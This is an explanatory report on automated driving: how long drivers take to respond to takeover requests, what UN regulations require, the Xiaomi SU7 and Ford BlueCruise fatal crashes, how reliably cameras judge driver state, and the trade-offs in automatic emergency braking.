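A car can leave a fault to the driver only if the driver can take over before the fault does harm. Billings's view depends on drivers being able to do this fairly often, while the view that the driver should not be the backup depends on them failing too often to be relied on.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They define the takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Whatever remains after the first input is the buffer:

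time budget = takeover time + buffer

### From the alert to steady control

A driver who is reading a phone when a takeover request sounds has to notice the request, understand it, look up, put the phone down, and get their hands and feet to the controls. They then have to work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or steer, and do it without destabilizing the car.

Two studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that drivers take about the same time to reach the controls whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore seems to come from how long drivers take to understand the situation and decide what to do. A louder alert may get their hands on the wheel sooner without helping them understand or decide much faster.

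Researchers measure takeover time only up to the driver's first input, when the driver has just started to act. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fast responses were accompanied by smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of ordinary driving from 364 drivers, each centred on the moment an assistance system switched off. They analysed the 6,206 clips in which the car was simply keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, though usually only just before.

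In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing cases had not resolved after five seconds.

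This doesn't mean the drivers braked badly. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, the time to collision is s/c, and it keeps falling until the car is slowing by more than c²/s relative to the one ahead. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing by more than 2.5 metres per second squared relative to the one ahead, and the driver takes a moment to press the brake that hard.

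These drivers were supposed to be watching the road while using their assistance systems, and presumably nearly all of them chose when to take over. A driver looking up from a phone would probably need longer. The recordings came from cars with openpilot, an open-source driving system whose users may not be typical.

Many cars make the transition harder by turning off all automation at the driver's first input. In the simulator that Sun and colleagues used, pressing the brake ended the automation at once, so a driver who only wanted to slow down also had to steer. Wang and Zhou recommend that cars keep assessing the danger after the system disengages, while the driver's braking builds up. Shared steering avoids part of the problem because the driver's hands are already on the wheel.

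### How long drivers take

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published the best-known figures, from a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues saw little to gain from recalculating the average and did not do so. Instead, they warn against designing for the average driver and think the time budget should change with the driver and the situation.

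Their review also gives a much lower mean for real cars, 1.14 seconds over 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. This is weak evidence that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator, because the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were watching for trouble. Wang and Zhou's data can't provide a response time for ordinary drivers on the road, because most of their drivers took over without a request, so there was nothing to measure the time from.

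Simulator studies may well underestimate how long inattentive drivers need to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a Delft experiment, each driver took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same schedule. On a real motorway, the request might come after an hour and be the car's first in months. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

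They also found that takeovers were slower when drivers held a device or did something that occupied their eyes. Talking matters less. Liang and colleagues reproduce these mean takeover times, in seconds, from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues with a seven-second budget:

| Drivers | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
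| Younger, on a phone call | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Older, no other task | 2.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Older, on a phone call | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

Going from light to dense traffic added 0.9 to 1 second in every row. The phone call never added more than 0.4 seconds, and in one case the drivers on a call were slightly faster. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gold and colleagues that traffic made takeovers slower and worse, while a spoken task did not affect their timing and only slightly affected their quality.

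The kind of danger also affects how drivers take over. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while they talked, did a memory task or did nothing else. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while talking and the memory task had smaller effects on how drivers controlled the car. A pedestrian may be harder to deal with than a crashed vehicle because the driver has to predict where the pedestrian will go.

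Drowsiness is a more serious problem than conversation because it dulls the senses and slows movement. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, which can come from watching a machine for a long time and does not always make people sleepy. Either can delay a takeover, but a car can allow for them only if it detects them, which is difficult.

### Why drivers use the extra time

Sun and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. At that rate, extending the warning from six seconds to ten makes the driver about one second slower but leaves about three more seconds to spare.

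Drivers who respond more slowly often respond better. A driver with ten seconds' warning can check the mirrors before moving, while one with three may wrench the wheel. A designer could minimise takeover time by warning drivers later, but that would be a mistake.

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome follows an upside-down U, improving as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then declining slowly once the budget is longer than the driver needs. Nobody has yet measured the whole curve. The main arguments for the decline are that an overly long budget is inefficient and annoying, though drivers might also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, which would be dangerous. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, so the decline may start at a longer budget for some people.

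Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from five to 15 seconds. These figures should be treated with some caution because in eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Gold and colleagues, for example, compared five seconds with seven and recommended at least seven. Such results show that short budgets are bad, but they don't establish how much time is enough. The same weakness affects the average buffer of six seconds that Liang and colleagues derive from the table. In 2021, Li, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit.

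### Slow drivers and the average

Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which the slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds under non-urgent conditions.

A worked example shows what this does to a fixed budget. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal curve, a standard right-skewed shape, with a median of 2.4 seconds and the meta-analysis mean of 2.72. The shape is an assumption, but it gives roughly the spread that many of the experiments report. The last column uses the four-second buffer from Li, Wang and colleagues:

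| Time budget | Drivers who have done nothing when it ends | Drivers with less than four seconds of buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7% | 96% |
| 7 seconds | 1.6% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Seven seconds, a common budget in experiments, looks adequate in the middle column and poor in the last one. The table makes the longer budgets look a little better than they are, because it ignores drivers' tendency to respond more slowly when they have more time. If everyone took 0.75 seconds longer with ten seconds than with seven, the 3% would become about 6%. Even 0.2% is one driver in 500, which would mean many cases across a large fleet.

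### Adapting the request to the driver

Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long this driver will need to take over in this situation and adding a suitable buffer. But the car has to make the prediction before it issues the request. If it predicts three seconds, adds four and the driver takes six, only one second is left. Because underestimating may cause a crash and overestimating causes only some inconvenience, a sensible system would allow much more time than its best guess.

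In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave drivers in a simulator four, eight or 12 seconds to take over on rural and urban roads while they were typing or searching a screen. A second experiment compared a display in the driver's line of sight with one lower down. The two experiments had 37 and 29 participants. Gomaa and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time when the surroundings are complicated and the reason for the takeover is not hazardous, and less time for hazards in simple surroundings.

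The second recommendation seems doubtful. If a car detects a hazard 12 seconds ahead, giving the driver only four seconds to take over means delaying the request by eight. The reaction timer also stopped when the driver pressed a button on the wheel, which shows that the driver was ready to begin but not that they understood the road.

Another approach is to alert the driver twice, first with an early cue that a takeover may be needed and later with an unmistakable request to take over. The early cue gives the driver time to look around, but drivers may learn to ignore it if it comes too soon or too often.

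Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an early cue using a peppermint scent, which an experimenter released either three seconds before an audible request or at the same time. Technical problems left 33 of the 54 planned trials, from 18 people. Two of eight drivers reported noticing the early scent, compared with eight of 13 when it accompanied the sound. With so few trials, the study can't show whether early cues help, and the researchers don't claim that it does. In a pilot test, people had noticed the scent about three seconds after its release, so the "early" cue may have reached drivers at about the same time as the sound. Lead time should therefore be measured from when the driver notices the cue, which can be later than when the system releases it.

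Adapting the time budget also requires the car to know early enough that the driver will need to take over. It can choose when to ask the driver to take over for a motorway exit, but not for an obstacle it has only just detected.

### Ten seconds in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the same minimum requirements for everyone using automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car by themselves on motorway-type roads. A car that issues a takeover request must keep driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. It must also switch off whatever its built-in screens are showing, though this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

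The request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, or by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the driver does none of these, the car must begin the manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request starts. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

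The car may begin at once after a severe failure. The regulation's examples include loss of the power supply, failing brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe. A single failed sensor does not count unless something else also affects safe operation. In the opening example, the car would therefore ask the driver to take over as soon as the camera failed, but it would normally have to keep steering with its remaining sensors for at least ten seconds. A car with no other way to find its lane could hardly do this safely.

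The car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts the manoeuvre, but the driver may reach the danger sooner. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 120 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 472 metres. For roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car only has to issue the request when it detects the problem. If the problem is 200 metres away, a car at 120 km/h reaches it in six seconds unless it slows down, and the regulation relies on emergency braking or swerving to prevent the collision.

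The wait can also be much longer than ten seconds. The car treats a driver as available if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. It may then warn an unavailable driver for up to 15 seconds before it issues the takeover request. A driver who fell asleep just after showing both signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or 1.8 km at 120 km/h, before the car had to consider stopping. A delay this long is acceptable only because the automation is still driving.

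### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

An assistance system does not have to give the driver anything close to ten seconds to take over. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, in China's Anhui province, where roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Three university students died. Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025) reports that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h under Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's assistance system.

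Xiaomi published a log of the last minutes, which 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* ("Xiaomi SU7 crash and fire on expressway ends in tragedy"), reproduce:

| Clock time | Time from the obstacle alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | 17 minutes before | The assistance system comes on |
| 22:28:17 | 16 minutes before | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | 7 minutes 36 seconds before | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
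| 22:44:24 | 0 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | 1 second | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | 2 seconds | The driver turns the wheel 1 degree right and presses the brake pedal 38% of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | 2 to 4 seconds | The car hits the barrier |

The log leaves the time of the impact uncertain by two seconds. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) ("Three questions about the terrible Xiaomi SU7 crash") puts the car about 64 metres from the obstacle when the alert sounded. The last reported speed before the impact was 97 km/h. At an average of about 106 km/h, the car would cover 64 metres in 2.2 seconds, which fits an impact at the early end of that two-second range.

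The driver took over within about a second, much faster than the average in the meta-analysis. By then the car was roughly 32 metres from the barrier. Stopping in that distance from 116 km/h would require decelerating at about 16 metres per second squared, around twice what a car can normally manage on a dry road. Even braking as hard as the tyres allowed, at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have hit the barrier at about 83 km/h.

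KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, adapted from the business publication 36Kr, criticises the combination of sharp steering and gentle braking, and quotes an engineer who called sudden steering at high speed extremely dangerous. The criticism may be fair, but Liang and colleagues associate this kind of hurried response with tight time budgets. KrASIA adds that automatic emergency braking apparently did not engage. The car would have had to brake at about 8 metres per second squared from the instant of the alert to stop just short of the barrier, and no driver could have started braking within the first second.

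The alert came too late for inattentive drivers, the people alerts are mainly meant to help. Drivers using an assistance system have to watch the road, and one who was watching might have seen the roadworks well before the car did, which would have given them more than two seconds to respond.

The cause of the crash is for the investigators to determine, and in August 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) was still deferring to the official findings. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* reports that Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s in September 2025 because the system was deficient in recognising, warning about and handling certain extreme situations. The recall makes it more plausible that a late alert contributed to the crash, but doesn't prove it.

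Late handovers also affect who pays. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets injured people claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car and the driver's fault together caused the harm. 每经网 (2026), a business news site, says this may end systems that shift blame to the driver by switching off a second before a crash. Courts may also order manufacturers to hand over complete event records. This matters because the public timeline of the SU7 crash comes from Xiaomi, which has an obvious interest in it.

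### When a request is not a real offer

A takeover request is almost useless when less than about three seconds remain, because the average driver will have barely touched the controls when time runs out. The car should brake or steer by itself if it can, and sound the alert as it does so. It should not give up control just because it has alerted the driver.

With a time budget of three to seven seconds, a typical driver can act, but probably not well. The mean takeover time plus the four-second buffer is 6.7 seconds, so a shorter budget suits only drivers who are already watching the road, preferably with their hands on the wheel. For a driver who is awake but busy with something else, 10 seconds seems a reasonable minimum in light traffic and 11 in dense traffic. These figures are rough because they combine results from different experiments. No fixed budget is enough for a driver who is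 asleep, and whatever the budget, the car needs a fallback for the few drivers who take 20 seconds.

A car's sensors limit how much warning it can give the driver. An industry insider told 36Kr that camera systems like the SU7's detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but much less reliably beyond 60. A car at 116 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.1 seconds. It could give the driver seven seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle at that distance only if it were travelling at 51 km/h or less.

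## Can the car tell what state the driver is in?

The warning a driver needs depends on the driver's state, so the car has to judge that state before it can decide how long to wait for the driver, or whether to wait at all. Sometimes the fault is the driver's state itself, and then that judgement is the only grounds for the car to intervene.

### From a camera image to a judgement

Most of the evidence comes from a small camera pointed at the driver's face. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US government's crash investigators, describes how Ford's version works:

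1. The camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software estimates where the driver is looking.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer runs while the gaze stays outside that zone.
4. When the timer reaches five seconds, the system classifies the driver as distracted and issues an alert.

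Only the first step is a measurement. The others apply rules that engineers chose, and different engineers choose differently. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how the European safety-rating programme awards points to new cars, uses these definitions:

| Judgement | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
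| Short distractions | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Drowsiness | More than 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 to 9, or an equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

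Drowsiness differs from the other states because the Karolinska scale normally relies on people reporting how sleepy they feel. The camera therefore has to predict that feeling from the driver's face. Euro NCAP also gives credit for detecting alcohol or drugs, but sets no comparable threshold for them.

A sensor in the steering column can also detect the small forces of a hand on the wheel, and unsteady steering can indicate a sleepy driver. Researchers measure heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. According to Azimi and colleagues, these signals can reveal changes in readiness while the driver's behaviour looks the same. They are easier to measure in a simulator than in a family car.

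### Which judgements are reliable

Cameras are fairly good at detecting where a driver's eyes point. The NTSB gives the maximum error of Ford's system as 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 cm at the bottom of the windscreen, which is accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the central screen. But 50 metres ahead, the same error is 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, so the camera can't establish whether the driver is looking at a stopped lorry or the car beside it.

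Investigators tested the system by having one person look at marked points in a parked Ford, with and without a phone in hand. The system correctly identified whether the person was looking at the road or the interior in 12 of 15 trials and was inconsistent in one. In the other two, the person was looking at a phone held above the steering wheel, but the system recorded them as looking through the windscreen.

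Closed eyes should also be fairly easy to detect if the camera can see them. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for eye openings from 6 to 12 mm, presumably because software could mistake a narrow eye for a half-closed one. It accepts that very dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel may stop the camera from monitoring the driver, as long as the car warns the driver of this within ten seconds. This is a sensible rule, since reporting the problem is much safer than guessing the driver's state.

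Drowsiness is harder to detect, especially when the car is steering. Ford has a separate drowsiness system that monitors variability in the driver's steering, so it works only while the driver steers by hand. A driver who lets the car steer for an hour on an empty motorway may well become sleepy, and this system would not detect it.

Alcohol impairment is even harder to detect. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) cites two research reviews from 2024 that found no technology on the market that could accurately detect a drunk driver without the driver having to do anything. The agency calls the current error rate around the legal alcohol limit unacceptably high but gives no figure. Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to report a true positive rate, the share of real cases that a system detects. That rate alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that flagged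 every driver would score 100%.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, provided they keep watching the road. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which the monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, or as looking ahead, until impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver alternated between the central screen and the road, looking at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The driver had been following directions to a charging station.

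Ford's five-second timer reset when the driver looked at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, so a driver could look away about 96% of the time without triggering an alert. The driver in San Antonio had looked away long enough to receive two alerts, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away, over Euro NCAP's limit of ten. Euro NCAP also requires a two-second look at the road before the count starts again. It is unclear whether a third alert would have prevented the crash, because the driver had gone back to the screen after the first two.

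The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two people. A Mach-E travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a 72 km/h limit hit a stationary car and pushed it into another. The system recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the impact. An image from two seconds before the impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't see anything held between the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit. Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect alcohol or drowsiness.

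The two failures need different remedies. In San Antonio the camera measured the driver's glances well enough, but the software needed to add them up. Doing that in Philadelphia would not have helped, because the measurement was misleading. The NTSB recommended that Ford fix both problems. Shepardson, a journalist, reports that Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk.

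### One driver in a thousand

Drivers often glance at screens, but drunk or unconscious drivers are rare. That rarity makes false interventions a much bigger problem than a system's accuracy suggests, as it does with rare dangers on the road.

Suppose that one driver in 1,000 is unfit to drive, and that a system correctly classifies 99.9% of unfit drivers and 99.9% of fit drivers. In a million trips, it detects 999 of the 1,000 unfit drivers. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 fit drivers, which is another 999. So half of its interventions involve people who are fit to drive.

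In general, if u is the share of drivers who are unfit, d the share of unfit drivers the system detects and f the share of fit drivers it wrongly flags, then

P(unfit | flagged) = (u × d) / (u × d + (1 − u) × f)

With one unfit driver in 1,000, a million trips produce these results:

| Accuracy for fit and unfit drivers | Unfit drivers flagged | Fit drivers flagged | Share of flagged drivers who are unfit |
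|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Even a system that detected every unfit driver would be wrong about as often if it still flagged 0.1% of fit drivers. The only effective improvement is to flag fewer fit drivers, which usually means missing more unfit ones.

The errors probably aren't spread evenly across drivers either. If they were, someone who made 1,000 trips a year would experience about one error a year. But a driver's drooping eyelids or unusual eye movements look the same to the camera on every trip, so a few people could face repeated false interventions while most never experience one.

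### The American law on impaired drivers

In November 2021 the United States passed a law that depends on solving this problem. It required the government to mandate technology in new passenger cars that passively detects an impaired driver, a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both, and can then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The final rule was due by November 2024 but still hasn't been issued. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responds to social media posts claiming otherwise.

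NHTSA, which has to write the rule, told Congress in February 2026 that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year, including sober drivers being stopped and drunk ones being allowed to drive. The agency knew of no technology that anyone claimed came close to that accuracy.

NHTSA's estimate of how many trips would be wrongly stopped may be too low. The agency cites 227 billion car trips a year and 127 million episodes of drunk driving, or about one in every 1,800 trips. If every car had a 99.9% accurate system, these systems would wrongly stop about 227 million trips by sober drivers and correctly stop about 127 million by drunk ones. NHTSA doesn't show how it reached its lower figure, which would fit a period when only some cars had the technology.

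Supporters of the law reply that it could prevent many deaths. In a letter to NHTSA published by Dingell's office (2025), Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján point out that crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 people in 2023. They cite an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year. Saving that many would require nearly every car to have the technology and the systems to miss very few drunk drivers.

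The lives saved can be roughly weighed against the false stops in dollars. NHTSA puts the cost of each death at about $14.1 million, so 10,000 lives are worth $141 billion, or about $620 for each of the 227 million wrongly stopped trips. If a false stop costs the driver less than this on average, the lives saved outweigh the errors. A taxi fare or a missed appointment usually costs less, although somebody stranded at night or unable to reach a hospital could lose far more. So at 99.9% accuracy the supporters have a stronger case than the number of errors suggests. At 99% there would be ten times as many false stops, so the break-even cost would fall to about $62 and the case would be much weaker.

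When the car assesses the driver also matters. NHTSA thinks that preventing a car from setting off is likely to be effective, but warns that stopping one in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. A breath or touch sensor could test the driver before departure. A system that judges drivers by their behaviour has to monitor their driving first, and Euro NCAP allows up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more for this. By then the driver may be on a motorway, where stopping the car by mistake is most dangerous.

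Errors do less harm when the car's response is milder. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that react to a drowsy or drunk driver by making their collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive, so they warn or intervene earlier. If half the flagged drivers are fit, half of these adjustments are unnecessary, but a fit driver loses little from a slightly earlier warning. Evidence that is wrong half the time would hardly justify leaving a driver at the roadside.

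### Asking the driver

The car can identify an unresponsive driver more reliably than a drunk one because it can prompt the driver to look up or touch the wheel and treat a lack of response as evidence. Either action takes little effort, so a fit driver has little reason not to respond. An unanswered collision warning is weaker evidence, because a driver may ignore it when the road is clear.

Suppose the 99% accurate system has flagged a driver, so the chance that the driver is unfit is 9%, and suppose "unfit" here means unconscious. The car then sounds an alert, which no unconscious driver responds to and 1% of fit drivers miss. If the driver doesn't respond, the probability that they are unconscious rises from 9% to 91%. A second alert of the same kind would add less evidence than the first, because a driver who missed one while wearing headphones will probably miss the next. Changing the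 signal, for example from a sound to a vibration, helps.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires such a sequence in assistance systems that control both steering and speed. In the original version of the regulation, these are the latest times for each step at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
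| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Alert to take control immediately | 13 seconds | No time set |
| The car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 600 metres in 18 seconds and a kilometre in 30. Manufacturers may skip steps or start at a later one. In the last step, the car stops itself, much like an automated driving system performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is safe. A driver who triggers this last step more than once must lose the use of the system until they restart the car.

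Euro NCAP's scheme can be much faster. A car may warn a driver after three to four seconds of looking away and classify the driver as unresponsive three seconds later. At 120 km/h, the car will have travelled about 200 to 230 metres since the driver looked away. To earn the points for this state, the car must intervene, not just warn. The scheme describes an emergency function that keeps the car in its lane, or moves it somewhere safer, and slows it to a stop or below 10 km/h.

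A seven-second threshold can wrongly classify a healthy driver as unresponsive when they are searching the footwell for a dropped phone. For those seconds, though, the danger is much the same as if the driver had fainted. This mistake does little harm if the car slows gently at first and the driver can end the intervention by looking up.

Checking for hands on the wheel gives the car a second way to assess the driver, but regulators are making this check optional. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted amendment that allows systems to skip the requests to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring in the UN working party's 2026 changes but had reservations about allowing more hands-free driving, because it could bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. Without the hands-on check, the car relies mainly on the driver's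 eyes, and that evidence misled Ford's system.

Asking the driver to respond also identifies only drivers who can't. A drunk or distracted driver can pass this test repeatedly. The driver in Philadelphia received an alert 26 seconds before the crash and was facing forwards again by the last five seconds. Regulation 171 lets a look at the road count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds if the manufacturer considers that sufficient in the situation. It requires a strategy for repeated short looks away but doesn't limit their total.

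### Looking, understanding and being ready

UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that monitoring systems can't yet directly assess whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that can hold a conversation. As it approaches unfamiliar roadworks, the car asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver has understood the road layout, or only that the driver did as the car asked. The reply could express confidence in the car or a wish to be helpful, rather than an ability to drive through the roadworks.

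Feng distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different rates. A driver can be looking at the road within a second of an alert and still be several seconds from being able to control the car.

A car that talks to its driver also changes the behaviour it is trying to measure. A driver who notices the blocked lane unprompted has probably understood something about the road, but one who looks at it because the car mentioned it may not have, even though the camera records the same gaze. Software trained on unprompted glances could therefore overestimate how much a prompted driver understands. Feng thinks engineers can sometimes correct this by retraining or recalibrating the software, but will sometimes need to add the preceding conversation to its inputs.

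Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It is unclear whether they would have taken over any better. If not, a car that talks with a tired driver could help the driver pass the monitoring test without making the driver any safer. Simple alerts have a milder version of the same problem, because a look at the road just after a chime mainly shows that the driver heard it.

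Asking a driver which lane is open gives better evidence of readiness than asking "Are you ready?", because the driver has to look at the road and interpret it rather than just say yes. The lane question also takes longer to answer. At 120 km/h, the car travels 100 metres during a three-second exchange, and the exchange takes the driver's attention just when the driver needs to study the road. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the car's decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The car must also have a safe way to continue if the answer is unclear or never comes.

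Testing whether such questions work is difficult, because a car might ask them mostly on easy roads or of drivers who were already responsive. Those drivers would take over well even without the questions. Feng recommends randomised comparisons in simulators, judged by how well the driver later controls the car. Until somebody has done them, a spoken assurance is a weak reason for a car to give up the steering. A better reason would be a few seconds of steady steering by the driver while the car can still correct a mistake.

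## Do automatic interventions prevent more harm than they cause?

Automatic emergency braking activates when the car is about to hit something and the driver isn't doing enough to avoid it. It doesn't need to detect whether the driver is drunk, asleep or reading a message. The system acts within a second or two, and millions of cars have it, so its record is the best test of whether cars that intervene automatically do more good than harm.

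### How emergency braking works

Besides braking for a driver who has done nothing, the system can add force when the driver is braking too gently, according to NHTSA. Carmakers choose different timings. For a car approaching a stationary lorry at 80 km/h, the sequence might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Detect:** A radar, a camera or both pick up the lorry, and software works out whether it is in the car's path.
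2. **Estimate the time to collision:** At 56 metres, the car has 2.5 seconds.
3. **Warn:** The car sounds an alert while the driver still has time to respond.
4. **Brake partly:** At 1.7 seconds, the car starts to slow by 4 metres per second squared, about half of what its brakes can do. The jolt also alerts the driver.
5. **Brake fully:** After another 0.6 seconds, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops about half a metre short of the lorry.

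If another vehicle cuts in close ahead, there may be no time for the warning or the partial braking.

A car that goes straight to full braking can wait a little longer, until about 1.4 seconds before the collision. Any further delay means that it hits the lorry:

| Time to collision when full braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | The car just stops in time |
| 1.2 seconds | 30 km/h |
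| 1.0 seconds | 42 km/h |
| 0.8 seconds | 52 km/h |
| 0.6 seconds | 60 km/h |

Waiting reduces false interventions because the software gets more sensor readings and drivers who were going to brake or steer anyway have more time to do it. Even braking at 0.6 seconds removes about 44% of the car's kinetic energy before impact, so a cautious designer might accept some low-speed collisions in exchange for fewer false interventions.

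That compromise gets worse as speed rises. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before the collision to stop in time, which is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Steering around an obstacle takes roughly the same time at any speed. For example, moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car can therefore wait until the driver has almost no chance of steering clear. At 100 km/h, it has to brake 0.8 seconds before that point, when some drivers are still about to change lanes. Perfect sensors wouldn't solve this, because the car still wouldn't know what the driver intends to do.

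### Cars that warn and cars that brake

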